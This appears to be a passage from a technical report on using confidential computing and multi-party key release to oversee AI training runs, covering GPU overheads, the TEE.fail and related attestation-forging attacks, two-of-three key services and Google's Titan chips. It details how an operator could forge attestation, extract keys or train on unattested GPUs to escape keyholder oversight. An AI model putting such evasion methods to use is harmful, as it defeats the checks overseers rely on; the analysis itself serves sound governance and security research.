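Few measurements of the H100's performance in confidential computing mode were published in its early years. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) noted that there was little research on the speed of AI inference (running a trained model to answer requests) on GPUs in this mode. Nvidia's 2025 release notes give one figure for eight-GPU Hopper systems, a slowdown of up to 10%, and attribute it to a single version of Nvidia's communication library.

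The data on Blackwell are better. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs on the same server of eight B200s with confidential computing on and off. It added almost no overhead to the arithmetic inside the GPU. The overhead came from the boundaries, in two forms.

The host pays a fixed charge of about 12 microseconds each time it submits a piece of work to the GPU, because each submission crosses an encrypted command channel. If producing the next word of an answer takes $n$ submissions, the added time is roughly

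$$\Delta t \approx 12\ \mu\text{s} \times n$$

In one test, common inference software made about 185 submissions per step, which was predicted to add 2.2 milliseconds. The measured step time rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Software that bundles its submissions avoids most of this delay, which is why the same GPU can lose 2% of its speed with one program and 39% with another.

The second source of overhead is encrypting traffic between GPUs. In tests, this reduced bandwidth by 10 to 18% and made small transfers about four times slower. Better software cannot remove this overhead, which matters most in training, where GPUs constantly exchange results.

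Other measurements are less favourable. Yin and Wang (2026), of the Phala network, found that a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed but lost 13 to 27% of its throughput when serving a language model. Tinfoil (2026), a company that offers confidential AI services, measured larger losses in training than Asad and Grunseid did.

| Source | Job on Blackwell | Loss with the mode on |
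|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference, well-configured software | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference on one GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Nvidia | Inference on a B300 system, tuned software | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | Inference | 13–27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Tinfoil | Training | 18–32% |

Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance with confidential computing turned on, which is near the top of its own range. All four sources have a commercial interest in the technology, so none has an obvious reason to exaggerate the performance loss. The spread in reported losses seems to come mainly from differences in software and workload. A tenant who rents a GPU to run a trained model can probably keep the loss to a few percent with care.

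None of these studies measured training across many servers. The performance loss there would probably be larger, because confidential computing mode disables GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly, so data must pass through both host processors. If the loss of 10 to 13% held for the whole cluster of 20,000 GPUs, the company would lose the equivalent of 2,000 to 2,600 GPUs.

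### Who the mode protects, and from whom

Nvidia's *What Is Confidential Computing?* promises data owners protection from the model provider, the infrastructure operator and privileged insiders. Confidential computing is therefore meant to protect the tenant from the operator, whereas multi-keyholder authorization has to restrain the chip's owner for the benefit of people who may have no relationship with the chip.

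This difference explains why the operator can leave the mode off. Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who can already change the GPU's configuration, load different firmware or physically remove the card. If a hostile operator switches the mode off, the tenant's keys and data are erased first and the tenant can detect the change, but the mode does not try to prevent the switch. A hospital that sees a failed attestation report will not upload its records, which is enough to protect them.

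A GPU works normally with confidential computing mode off. For their benchmark, Asad and Grunseid ran their training jobs on the same eight B200s with the mode on and off, and the jobs finished sooner with it off.

When confidential computing mode is fully on, the driver accepts no work until someone sets a "GPU-Ready" bit. Nvidia's attestation software normally sets it after a successful check, but according to the release notes, users can also set it by hand. The bit helps protect tenants who might otherwise send data to an unchecked GPU, but a company that doesn't want to run the check can easily bypass it.

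Nvidia also excludes availability from its guarantees. The mode does not prevent an operator from cutting a virtual machine off from the network or disconnecting its power. Nvidia makes the same exclusion for confidential containers, a version of the technology for smaller units of software. This is reasonable for a tenant, because an interrupted job leaks nothing, but it limits what keyholders could build on top. Suppose they ran a program in a confidential virtual machine that monitored the cluster and raised an alarm when it detected an unapproved training run. The company could not alter the program, but could turn it off. The program would control the cluster only if the GPUs stopped working whenever it stopped sending signals, and no Nvidia GPU does that.

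Even if Nvidia made the mode permanent, so that no administrator could switch it off, it would not restrain the company in the example as the keyholders want. The mode lets the tenant choose which program to run, and the company would be the tenant as well as the owner and operator. It could set up its own confidential virtual machine, verify its own GPUs and start its own training run.

When the company rents its chips out, the mode may even make oversight harder. A regulator might want cloud providers to watch for customers who train dangerous models, but the mode is designed to stop providers from seeing what their customers do. A customer could still choose to prove which program it is running, using evidence from the host processor, but oversight would depend on somebody requiring that proof.

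### Refusing to deal with unattested chips

The best answer to this argument is that customers, model developers and regulators could all insist on a valid report that the mode is on, which a GPU with the mode off cannot produce. An owner who left the mode off would then have a working chip but nobody to do business with.

Companies already use attestation commercially. Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too large for its devices, to Nvidia GPUs on Google Cloud. Nvidia says systems can verify that nobody has tampered with the infrastructure before sending it sensitive data. Nvidia has also published a reference design for AI companies that want to run proprietary models on machines their customers control. In this design, a developer can withhold the model's decryption key from a machine that hasn't been attested. In a newer arrangement, Confidential Bare-Metal,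 the model's owner operates and verifies dedicated machines, and the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted area.

The last two cases matter most for the argument because the party kept out may be the one that possesses the chips. A customer who owns H100s can use the developer's model only on the developer's terms. The mode can therefore restrain a chip's owner, provided that the owner wants something from a party that checks whether the mode is on.

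The reply is therefore right about much of the market, and a government could make it right about more. The law could require hospitals, banks and public agencies to buy only AI services that run on attested machines. It could also require anyone who sells a model to show attestation evidence from its training run, so that buyers could refuse a model the keyholders had never approved. Both rules would affect AI companies that depend on sales, and neither requires a new chip.

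But the reply depends on what the owner needs from others, and a large training run needs little once the chips have arrived. The company has its own data, programs and staff to run the cluster, so no outside party holds a key that it could withhold. A rule about sales would affect the finished model only later, and it would not affect a model that the company used internally or gave away, or one that a state trained for its own military.

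Refusal also has no effect on chips the owner never offers for inspection. The company could keep 2,000 of its 20,000 GPUs in confidential mode for customers and train on the other 18,000. Every customer would receive a genuine report about the GPU they were using, but no report would cover the other 18,000. A single GPU could also spend a month on an unapproved run with confidential mode off and then, after a reset, pass attestation for the hospital, because the report does not cover past jobs.

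## The host processor and the TEE.fail attack

A GPU in confidential computing mode is only as well protected as the processor in the same server. The GPU protects data on its side of the connection, and a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor protects it on the other. In October 2025, researchers showed with the TEE.fail attack that somebody with physical access to a server could break the processor's protection using less than \$1,000 of equipment. They then ran work outside any TEE and still passed Nvidia's attestation, using a valid report from a GPU in another computer.

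### What the GPU leaves to the processor

The hospital's patient records reach the confidential virtual machine before they reach the GPU. Software in the virtual machine handles them in plaintext, alongside Nvidia's driver and the driver's copies of the session keys. The virtual machine usually also requests the GPU's attestation report, then checks it or forwards it to a verification service. In *PAL*M* (2026), a paper on proving properties of AI models, the virtual machine also has to obtain the GPU's attestation itself before it can trust the device. The paper's threat model excludes attackers who tap the memory connection or swap one GPU for another.

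The hospital therefore needs evidence about two chips from two manufacturers. In the process NVIDIA described in July 2026, its attestation service checks the GPU's report together with measurements from the processor. The customer sends secrets into the virtual machine only after this check.

An attacker who can read the virtual machine's memory gets the records, the secrets and the session keys. An attacker who can forge its report doesn't need to read that memory, because the hospital will send its records to an unprotected machine, believing it to be protected.

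According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), a small Intel program on the server signs each Intel report with an attestation key. A second Intel program signs that key with a provisioning key, which is specific to the processor and certified by Intel. Both programs run in SGX, Intel's older TEE, which protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. Anyone who learns the provisioning key can use it to sign attestation keys of their own.

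### What the attackers needed

Six researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix disclosed the attack on 28 October 2025. *TEE.fail*, a poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes an attacker who has physical access to the server and controls its operating system. The attacker places an interposer, a device that records traffic, between the processor and one of its memory modules, and uses the operating system to steer the protected program while the interposer is recording.

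The equipment cost less than \$1,000. The researchers bought outdated measuring instruments second-hand and needed only tweezers and simple soldering irons to build the interposer. They compare this with about \$170,000 in a 2020 paper by Lee and colleagues on an earlier attack of the same type. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, estimates the time needed at about 15 minutes.

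The attack works against servers with DDR5, the current generation of server memory. According to Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), it affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6. The researchers also broke AMD's SEV-SNP on Zen 5, the newest processors SEV-SNP supported.

### Why the encrypted memory leaks

Confidential virtual machines encrypt everything they write to memory, so the interposer records only ciphertext. The weakness is that the encryption is deterministic. If $p$ is a block of data, $a$ is its address in memory and $k$ is the secret key, the processor writes

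$$c = E_k(a, p)$$

and nothing else enters the calculation. Whenever a program writes the same data to the same address, the same ciphertext appears on the connection. The encrypted link between the driver and the GPU doesn't have this problem, because a message count enters each calculation and makes two identical messages look unrelated.

Suppose the hospital's program stores a thousand patients' test results, each positive or negative, one after another at the same address. An observer without the key sees only two different ciphertexts and so knows which patients share a result. If the observer knows one patient's result, they can work out the rest.

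A cryptographic key is far too long to guess this way. But signing software usually works through the key a few bits at a time, so each step handles one of a small number of possible values. Intel describes the result as a dictionary that translates ciphertext back into plaintext for such data.

AMD had already responded to software attacks that exploited the same property by adding ciphertext hiding to its Zen 5 processors. This feature stops the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, from reading their encrypted memory. It does not stop a device attached to the memory connection from reading that memory.

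Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, did not use deterministic encryption, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues say Intel switched to deterministic encryption because it wanted to protect up to a terabyte on servers. Nondeterministic encryption with an 8-byte counter for each 64-byte block would need 128 gigabytes of counters for a terabyte of memory, and the processor would have to protect those from tampering as well.

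### What the researchers did with it

The researchers extracted the provisioning key from an Intel machine with "UpToDate" status, the highest level of trust in Intel's system. They could use the key to sign any SGX or TDX report, on any processor. The engineer at Ritual notes that one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification as "UpToDate".

The researchers then examined services that depend on these reports. BuilderNet uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Working on a copy that was not in production, the researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and profit by trading ahead of users. Secret Network, another blockchain project, keeps one master key inside SGX on every participating machine. The researchers took a private key directly from the protected program and used it to obtain the master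 key, without using the provisioning key. This suggests that better protection for Intel's own signing programs would not be enough.

On AMD processors, TEE.fail reports extracting signing keys from a widely used cryptographic library running inside a confidential virtual machine. It does not report stealing AMD's attestation key, which a separate security processor handles. The AMD attack therefore exposes the tenant's secrets, while the Intel attack also allows an attacker to forge attestation reports.

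### A report from another computer's GPU

For the Nvidia test, the researchers used dstack, a toolkit from the Phala network for running software inside TDX. They attacked two applications built on it, a chat interface for language models and a tool that hosts programming notebooks. Both applications passed Nvidia's attestation while running without TEE protection, because the researchers presented a report from a GPU in a different computer as their own.

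The attack used a real GPU report and real Nvidia certificates, without breaking the GPU. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a press account of the attack, Nvidia's GPUs do not bind their reports to the particular virtual machine they protect. Normally the software in the virtual machine makes up for this, because it communicates with its own GPU and would not pass on another GPU's report. Once the attacker can forge the virtual machine's report, nobody can be sure that this software is running.

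The nonce doesn't help either, because the attacker can forward the hospital's new random number to the distant GPU, which signs it. The hospital then receives a fresh signature from the wrong machine.

Keyholders could detect a crude version of this trick, because if one GPU supplied the reports for all 20,000 accelerators, its certificate would appear 20,000 times. But the company wouldn't need to borrow reports. Evidence about the training job comes from the host processor, so the company could run an unapproved program in its confidential virtual machines and forge processor reports containing the approved program's hash. Every GPU would report its own state accurately, and the auditor would see the same evidence that an approved run produces.

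### Other breaks, with and without a soldering iron

TEE.fail followed two similar attacks on DDR4, the previous generation of memory. WireTap, disclosed on 30 September 2025, also recorded memory traffic to extract an Intel signing key. TEE.fail extended this work to DDR5. Battering RAM, which appeared at about the same time, instead uses memory aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same location in memory. This may let an attacker reach protected data through an address that the processor doesn't guard.

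Some attacks need no physical access at all. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, broke the attestation of EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. AMD had designed the system so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger new firmware. The processor derives a different secret for each firmware version, and each secret is the hash of the one above it:

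$$s_{v-1} = H(s_v)$$

Firmware at version 10 receives $s_{10}$, from which it can calculate $s_9$ and all lower-numbered values. It cannot calculate $s_{11}$, because reversing the hash is impractical. The H100's attestation key relies on a similar idea.

The chain protects newer versions only as long as the root seed it starts from stays secret. Shen and Qin recovered the root seed and could then produce valid reports for any firmware version. An attacker needs full control of the host's software, including the ability to replace the board's firmware with an older release, but does not have to open the server. Shen and Qin reported two sets of flaws to AMD in January and April 2026, and AMD asked them not to publish the first until 12 May.

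| Attack | Access | Reported cost and time | Processors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access | Under \$1,000, under 45 minutes | Intel with DDR4 | Forged SGX reports |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access | Described as "low-cost" | Servers with DDR4 | Broke SGX protection |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under \$1,000, about 15 minutes | Intel and AMD with DDR5 | Forged SGX and TDX reports, stole keys from an AMD virtual machine |
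| Shen and Qin (2026) | Control of the host's software and firmware | No figure | AMD EPYC Milan | Forged reports for any firmware version |

For the company in the example, a software attack would be more convenient, because engineers could run it on many servers at once from their desks. At eight GPUs per server, the company's 20,000 accelerators need 2,500 servers. Using one interposer for 15 minutes on each server would take 625 hours, or about 26 days without a break. That is slow but feasible for a firm that employs its own technicians.

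Researchers had broken processor TEEs in software before TEE.fail. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp (2023) as the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against altered memory. It also lists HyperTheft (2024), which extracted the weights of AI models by observing encrypted memory. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with updates, but verifiers don't always require them. According to the same timeline, vulnerable machines kept their trusted status for months after researchers published SGX.Fail in 2022.

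### The manufacturers' reply

Intel responded to TEE.fail by repeating that such physical attacks are out of scope, meaning that it does not claim its products resist them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel also told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption engine through microcode, the updatable low-level instructions inside a processor. Processors already in servers will therefore keep the weakness, and Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

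The manufacturers' position is reasonable when the customer trusts the data centre. Intel and AMD built these features for tenants of large cloud providers, whose buildings have guards, cameras and biometric locks. A stranger can't get in to attach a device to a memory module, and a technician who tried would risk being seen. The attack matters more to blockchain networks, which let anyone join with their own machine as long as it sends a valid report.

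The company in the example is closer to the second group. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEEs as a way to separate whoever runs a chip from whoever secures it and whoever controls the data. When the company trains its own model, it both runs the chips and controls the data, and it also employs the guards at the door. Only the manufacturer is independent, and it does not promise protection against this attacker.

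### Tying a GPU to its host

Nvidia's combined check of the two reports, and a similar service from Intel (2026), make it harder for a customer to forget to check one of them. These services do not by themselves prove that both chips are in the same server. A forger with a stolen provisioning key can fake the processor's report and pair it with a real report from a GPU elsewhere, and both will pass.

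The TDISP standard goes further, because the confidential virtual machine accepts a device only after establishing trust with it. Once servers fully support the standard, it should be much harder to swap GPUs without an honest virtual machine detecting the change. But even then, people outside the server would rely on the processor's report as evidence that the encrypted link exists, so anyone who can forge that report can also claim a link that isn't there.

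Alternatively, the GPU could identify its host processor and include that identity in its own signed report. The processor would need a key that its owner cannot extract, because an owner with the key could fool the GPU as easily as they could fool the hospital. So this fix also has to wait for processors that resist an interposer.

Nvidia's own processors may eventually change this situation, because Nvidia makes both the processors and the GPUs in the Vera Rubin rack and could link them itself. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* does not explain how the Vera processors encrypt their memory, so it is unclear how well they would resist a physical attack.

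Confidential Bare-Metal removes the dependence on a confidential virtual machine by having the model's owner operate the whole machine. Super Protocol (2026), a company that sells confidential computing services, reports that Nvidia announced this option for existing Grace Blackwell systems on 21 October 2026. The model's owner must then build and secure the host's operating system and everything that runs on it. This may suit an AI developer that distrusts the company it rents the machine from, but it gives more control of the machine to the developer, the party that keyholders want to restrain.

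### Proving that a machine is in a known cloud

Since nobody can repair the processors, researchers have concentrated on verifying where they are. Ordinary companies don't need technical proof of location because, as the Ethereum research company Flashbots points out, they sign a contract with a cloud provider and can sue if something goes wrong. Customers who have no contract with the provider need some other evidence that the machine is in its building.

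Rezabek and colleagues propose adding a second report from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component in many servers that records what the machine loaded at start-up and signs the record. In their design, the cloud provider issues the TPM's certificate, and software inside the virtual machine links the TPM's record to the processor's report. A verifier accepts the two reports only if they describe the same machine, so an operator cannot combine reports from different machines. The team built a version on Google Cloud servers with TDX and described its overhead as practical.

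Other schemes rely on people or on signed lists:

- Proof of Cloud, an alliance of blockchain projects, sends human witnesses to confirm that a particular processor is under a particular provider's control. Its charter also plans cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring, but only the witnesses were operating when the Ritual engineer surveyed the field.
- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement would let an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. Intel had published a specification but had not yet released the tools, and AMD had announced no equivalent.
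- A customer can keep a list of processors known to be in secure places and refuse to send secrets to any others.

According to the same survey, Microsoft's cloud signs a statement that a confidential virtual machine runs on its premises, but Google's standard service for Intel and AMD machines did not. The engineer could start Google's published firmware in a home laboratory and get a report that looked the same as one from a Google data centre. Blockchain networks tightened admission after the 2025 attacks, and every network that published a response either already had controls beyond attestation or added them.

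### When the owner is the party under the rule

All of these schemes are meant to keep a machine out of hostile hands by having a trusted party, usually the cloud provider, vouch for its custody. If the company in the example owns the servers and the building, its signature would confirm that the machines are in its own data centre, but the auditor would learn nothing about what the company's technicians do there.

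Lists of approved processors fail for a similar reason. A list prevents the company from using a key extracted from a machine that isn't on it. But the company's own 2,500 servers would have to be on the list, and TEE.fail extracted a key from a processor with full trusted status. A witness who inspected a server could not vouch for it even a day later, because the company could have extracted its key in the meantime.

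Trusting the cloud provider is more plausible when it has no stake in the run. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party, assuming that it would lose far more in reputation and revenue by attacking its own servers than it could gain. In a later version, Rezabek et al. (2026) trust the provider only to maintain physical security and issue certificates correctly, not to keep the tenant's data confidential. This assumption is sensible for a provider that hosts a stranger's payment system, but much weaker for one that trains its own frontier models, since it would be protecting its own project.

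The Ritual engineer speculates that the US government could get a processor's root keys from Intel or AMD, if they keep copies, with an order like a national security letter. US authorities use these letters to demand records while forbidding the recipient to tell the customer, and they issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The letters cover customer records, so a demand for keys would probably need a different legal power. Still, an international body that shared a veto with the US government could not treat an American cloud provider as neutral if Washington wanted the run to go ahead.

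These objections would not apply if the company rented its accelerators from a provider that all three keyholders trusted. Its staff would never touch the servers, and the keyholders could rely on the provider's endorsement. But the provider would become a fourth party whose cooperation everyone needs. It could break the processors' protection itself, and the keyholders could not outvote it under the two-of-three rule.

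The keyholders could instead put their own inspectors in the company's building. An inspector who opened a server while an interposer was attached would find it, but the company could remove the device after 15 minutes and keep the key. Occasional visits could miss the attack, so inspectors would need tamper-evident seals or a constant watch on all 2,500 servers.

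## Releasing a model's key only with two of three approvals

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and once encrypted they can't be used without the decryption key. A key service is a server that stores such keys and releases them only under conditions its administrators have set. Companies can already buy key services that check an attestation report, and others that wait for several people to approve. Combining the two is the closest the regulator, the auditor and the international body could come to multi-keyholder authorization with existing products.

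### OpenAI's proposal and what companies built

*Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (OpenAI, 2024) proposed giving every GPU a cryptographic identity, so that a developer could encrypt model weights for one GPU or a group of them. The weights would stay encrypted until they reached the GPU, and only GPUs belonging to authorized parties could decrypt them. OpenAI proposed this because a company cannot keep its weights in an offline vault when users and researchers need them online. OpenAI called the technology nascent, expected it to have flaws, as confidential computing on processors had, and wrote that its success was "far from given".

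This proposal protects a developer from thieves, and the developer alone decides who is authorized. OpenAI took the same position in its later security statement for OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with governments. In that statement, the company promises that nobody gains access without its direct approval.

Nvidia has since built much of what OpenAI asked for into its reference design for running a developer's model on a customer's machines. The version for containers reached general release in May 2026 and supports the H100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000, according to Nvidia's *Reference Implementations*. Research use is free, but production use needs a licence. In Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, however, the key goes to the confidential virtual machine on the host processor, which decrypts the weights before the GPU receives them. Keeping the weights secret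 therefore depends on the kind of processor whose security TEE.fail broke.

Nvidia leaves the choice of key service open. The open-source version of its design uses Trustee, which checks evidence from the processor and the GPU against a policy and then releases the key. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes this process step by step, and no step involves a human approver. The edition of Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* for whole virtual machines uses software that supports several approvers, made by the data-security company Fortanix.

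According to Fortanix's *Group Quorum Policy*, administrators can require a set number of approvals before the service exports a key, decrypts with it or changes its state. The service emails the approvers, blocks the operation until enough of them agree, and logs their names. The sample policy in Fortanix's *Add Quorum Approval Policy* requires approval from two of three users.

In *Securing Enterprise Applications and AI Pipelines with Attestation Gated Secure Key Release*, an article on Fortanix's site, Gururaj (2025) claims that the company's products release keys only when attestation, policy and quorum conditions are all met. However, the article's step-by-step account of a release has no approval step, and neither the article nor the two guides describe approvers from separate organizations. Independent keyholders would have to combine the features themselves and test the result.

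They would also have to choose the settings carefully. A Fortanix policy can count approvals from any of a group's administrators, and adding users to a group needs no approval. Unless the policy names the three keyholders individually, whoever can add administrators might add two allies to approve the key's release. Plugins, small programs that run inside the service, bypass the policy by default, so the keyholders would need to read any already installed. Existing approvers must approve changes to the policy. Nvidia's customers have no comparable control over changes to GPU firmware.

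### One job on 1,000 GPUs

Suppose an outside developer agrees to let the company run its model on 1,000 of the company's 20,000 accelerators. At eight GPUs per server, that is 125 servers, each with one confidential virtual machine. Nvidia's sequence puts the key service on the customer's premises, but the keyholders would want it somewhere else, because the customer is the party they mean to restrain. The messages could then run in this order:

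1. The developer encrypts the weights, builds the virtual machine's image (all the software it will run) and stores the key in the service in a disabled state. The keyholders examine the image, and the service records its hash as the approved one.
2. The company describes the job and asks the service to enable the key. The regulator and the auditor approve, so the service enables it, even though the international body has not answered.
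3. The company starts 125 virtual machines from the approved image.
4. The verifier sends each virtual machine a new nonce. Each returns one processor report and eight GPU reports tied to that nonce, which makes 1,125 reports in all.
5. The verifier rejects stale evidence, unexpected firmware or software, revoked certificates and GPUs outside confidential computing mode. Each virtual machine that passes receives a short-lived certificate.
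6. The key service checks the certificate and sends the key to the virtual machine over an encrypted channel.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, passes them to its GPUs and starts answering requests.

Nvidia and Gururaj describe the exchange of evidence and keys. The vote to enable the key relies on Fortanix's option to require approval for changes to a key's state. The keyholders could instead vote on every use of the key, but 125 virtual machines would then make 125 requests that need at least 250 approvals, and every restart would add more. The evidence might also go stale while the keyholders deliberated.

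A dishonest administrator of the key service could still ignore the votes. In Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, a compromised key-release administrator is among the dangers the design does not protect against. Secret sharing, which OpenAI mentions as a way to protect offline keys, would remove this weakness. The developer chooses a random number $r$ and gives keyholder $i$ the share

$$s_i = K + r\,i \pmod p$$

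where $K$ is the model's key and $p$ is a large prime number. One share reveals nothing about $K$, because every possible key fits that share for some value of $r$. Any two shares are enough to recover it. The regulator's and the auditor's, for example, give

$$K = 2s_1 - s_2 \pmod p$$

Each keyholder could run a separate key service, check the reports independently and send its share of the key to the virtual machine, which would combine two shares. Nvidia's sequence has no step for combining shares, so the developer would have to add one to the virtual machine's image.

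### Five situations

An approved job runs as the keyholders intended. If one server has unapproved firmware, its virtual machine gets no key while the other 124 start. The disadvantage is that when the company changes a measured component, the service stops releasing keys to that server until somebody has reviewed and registered the new measurement, according to Nvidia's *Operations and Failure Handling*. A server that restarts while the key service is down also gets no key.

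A company administrator who tries to copy the weights will find only encrypted files on the server's disks. Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* tells customers to try remote login, debugging tools and a dump of the virtual machine's memory, and to confirm that none of them exposes the model or its key. Emergency access lets the operator restart or replace the virtual machine but does not include the key. The scheme therefore works well against an ordinary administrator, though Nvidia excludes side channels and physical attacks. Attestation also cannot protect against bad code in the approved image, so an image with a program that wrote the weights to a log would pass every check.

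The scheme fails if the company has an unencrypted copy of the model, either because it trained the model itself or because one of the developer's employees leaked it. The company can load that copy onto its GPUs with confidential computing mode off, without contacting the key service. The keyholders then see no request, and disabling the key doesn't stop the company from running the model.

The company can also use the 1,000 GPUs to train a new model. Nvidia's acceptance tests require that a GPU outside confidential mode gets no key, but a new model starts from random numbers, so it doesn't need one. The company would have the minor inconvenience of switching the mode off for whole servers, because Nvidia's container design does not support servers with only some GPUs in the mode.

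The keyholders could prevent some kinds of training. Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model, needs the decrypted weights. A company that trains on somebody else's data may also need a key for the data. *Seamless Attestation of Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs*, by Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, describes a design for confidential training in which the key service releases keys for both the model and the training data, and the program exits if it doesn't receive them.

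Finally, the company could forge its attestation, as TEE.fail made possible, and receive the model's key outside any TEE. It would then have a permanent unencrypted copy of the key. Forging the attestation of one of the 125 servers is enough, because they all use the same key. Neither requiring two approvals nor secret sharing would help, because the keyholders would all be judging the same false evidence.

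### Who needs the key

The scheme controls access to a key but does not change the chip, so it restricts only those who need the key. In the example, it restricts a company that wants to run another developer's model. It does not restrict the developer, who produced the weights and can keep a copy, or anyone running a model whose weights are public. It could still matter a great deal for a model that the company could not afford to reproduce, because the keyholders would decide whether the company could use it.

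A developer could put itself under the same rule by training inside attested virtual machines whose image encrypted every checkpoint (a saved copy of the unfinished model) with a key released only with two of three approvals. Yeluri and colleagues say their design keeps weights and checkpoints invisible outside the TEEs. If no unencrypted copy ever existed outside them, the developer would need the keyholders' approval to run its own model.

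This is the strongest version of the scheme, and it might suit developers who want to make a credible promise to each other or to a government. But the developer has to agree to it before training starts, and could still train a second model with confidential mode off. Preventing that would require chips that check for a licence themselves.

### Withdrawing an approval

Once the virtual machine has the key, the service cannot take it back. If the key's controller disables it, Nvidia expects decryption to fail the next time the model starts. A job already running continues, and Gururaj's short-lived certificates only limit new requests. Server failures would gradually force restarts, but a job on 125 servers could run for a long time before enough of them failed. The company can end the job at any time because it operates the machines, but the keyholders cannot.

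Disabling the key also requires two approvals, because Fortanix's approval setting applies to both enabling and disabling a key. If the auditor alone discovered a problem, it would have to persuade the regulator or the international body before it could even prevent the next restart.

The keyholders can gain more control by deciding what the approved image must do. Yeluri and colleagues note that attestation can be repeated periodically while a job runs. An image could request new permission after every million answers and erase the weights if the keyholders refused. Counting answers avoids the need for a trustworthy clock. Because the attestation report contains the image's hash, the keyholders can check that the image includes this code before they release the key. For training, they could encrypt the data in portions with separate keys and withhold the next key.

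Both methods would make approvals expire without any change to the GPU. But they depend on the TEE, so they would not stop a company that had forged the TEE's reports and extracted the model's key.

### What the approvers learn

An ordinary attestation report shows an approver that a particular image is running on genuine hardware with known settings. Nvidia recommends logging each key release with the virtual machine's identity, the image version, the policy version, the time and the decision. The log leaves out prompts, answers, customer data and confidential model names. The auditor could therefore confirm that 125 virtual machines had loaded the approved chat software, but could not learn what anyone used it for.

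Nvidia suggests that high-assurance customers may still want a source-code review, an outside audit or evidence of reproducible builds for the software in the hashed image. Reproducible builds let an independent party compile the source code and obtain an identical file.

*PAL*M* extends attestation to what a program did with a model or a dataset. For a training run, the processor's report includes hashes of the model's design, the training settings, the data and the finished weights. The data are the hardest part to attest because large training sets stay on ordinary disks and programs read them in random order, so the operator could alter a record after the program had hashed the whole file.

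The researchers therefore hash each record at the moment the program reads it. If $d_i$ is the record at position $i$, $h$ is a hash function and $q$ is a large prime number, the hash of a dataset that the program reads once is

$$H(D) = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q$$

The order of multiplication does not affect the product, so the program can read the records in any order. A changed, missing or repeated record would almost certainly give a different result.

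The tests used one H100 and an Intel processor with TDX. Training GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, took about 425 minutes, compared with 401 minutes without these measurements. Fine-tuning three models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters took at most 2.3% longer. The relative slowdown was much larger for short tasks. Answering a single prompt took roughly two to three times as long, mainly because the program also had to hash the model.

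The same method can attest that a model with a particular hash received a particular score on a particular test. Without seeing the model's weights, the auditor could require a test for dangerous capabilities and approve releasing the key only if the model passed. The auditor would still have to choose a good test and judge what the score meant.

The prototype ran on a single GPU, and the researchers leave proofs of distributed training to future work. In principle, each of the 125 servers could prove which share of the data it used, and the verifier could combine the hashes, but the researchers say that the complexity of verification and the possibility of corrupted servers need further study. A company that could forge processor reports could also forge these proofs.

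## Security in Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and AMD accelerators

Several of Nvidia's largest customers also design their own AI accelerators. Google has TPUs, Amazon has Trainium, Microsoft has Maia and Meta has MTIA. These companies use the chips mainly in their own data centres, for their own models or for cloud customers. AMD works more like Nvidia and sells its Instinct GPUs to other firms.

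Of these five companies, Google has published the most about the security of its accelerators. Its TPU servers have a hardware identity, verified boot and attestation. But Google designs, owns and operates the chips, and it also decides whether their attestation reports are acceptable.

### How Google identifies its machines

Google's servers get their identity from a separate chip called Titan. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes it as a low-power microcontroller that Google installs on servers, network equipment and other data-centre hardware. Titan can protect a server's main processor, a management controller or a machine-learning accelerator.

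Titan chips receive their identity in an automated secure room at a contractor's factory, with no people present. A machine connects the new chip to a "Scribe", another Titan chip covered in epoxy with tamper-evident markings. The Scribe sends provisioning firmware, and the new chip checks the firmware's signature using a public key in read-only memory. The new chip generates a secret with its own random number generator and burns it into its fuses. It derives a key pair from the secret and outputs only the public key, which the Scribe signs and Google stores in a registry. When a server later joins Google's network, Google can look up its Titan chip's public key in the registry.

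The Scribe never learns the secret. This process is stronger than the H100's, in which copies of the private key apparently exist briefly outside the chip.

Each Scribe keeps its signing key only in memory that loses its contents without power, so a thief who took a Scribe out of the factory would not get the key. Google also requires a set number of authorized people to take part in registering a new Scribe. This is a working example of multi-party approval, although Google does not mention any approvers from outside the company.

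### How a machine with a Titan chip starts

Titan sits between the protected processor and the flash memory that holds the processor's boot firmware, so it can read every byte before the processor runs any of it. The start-up has five main steps:

1. Titan holds the processor in reset while it runs its own unchangeable boot code, which tests Titan's memory for tampering.
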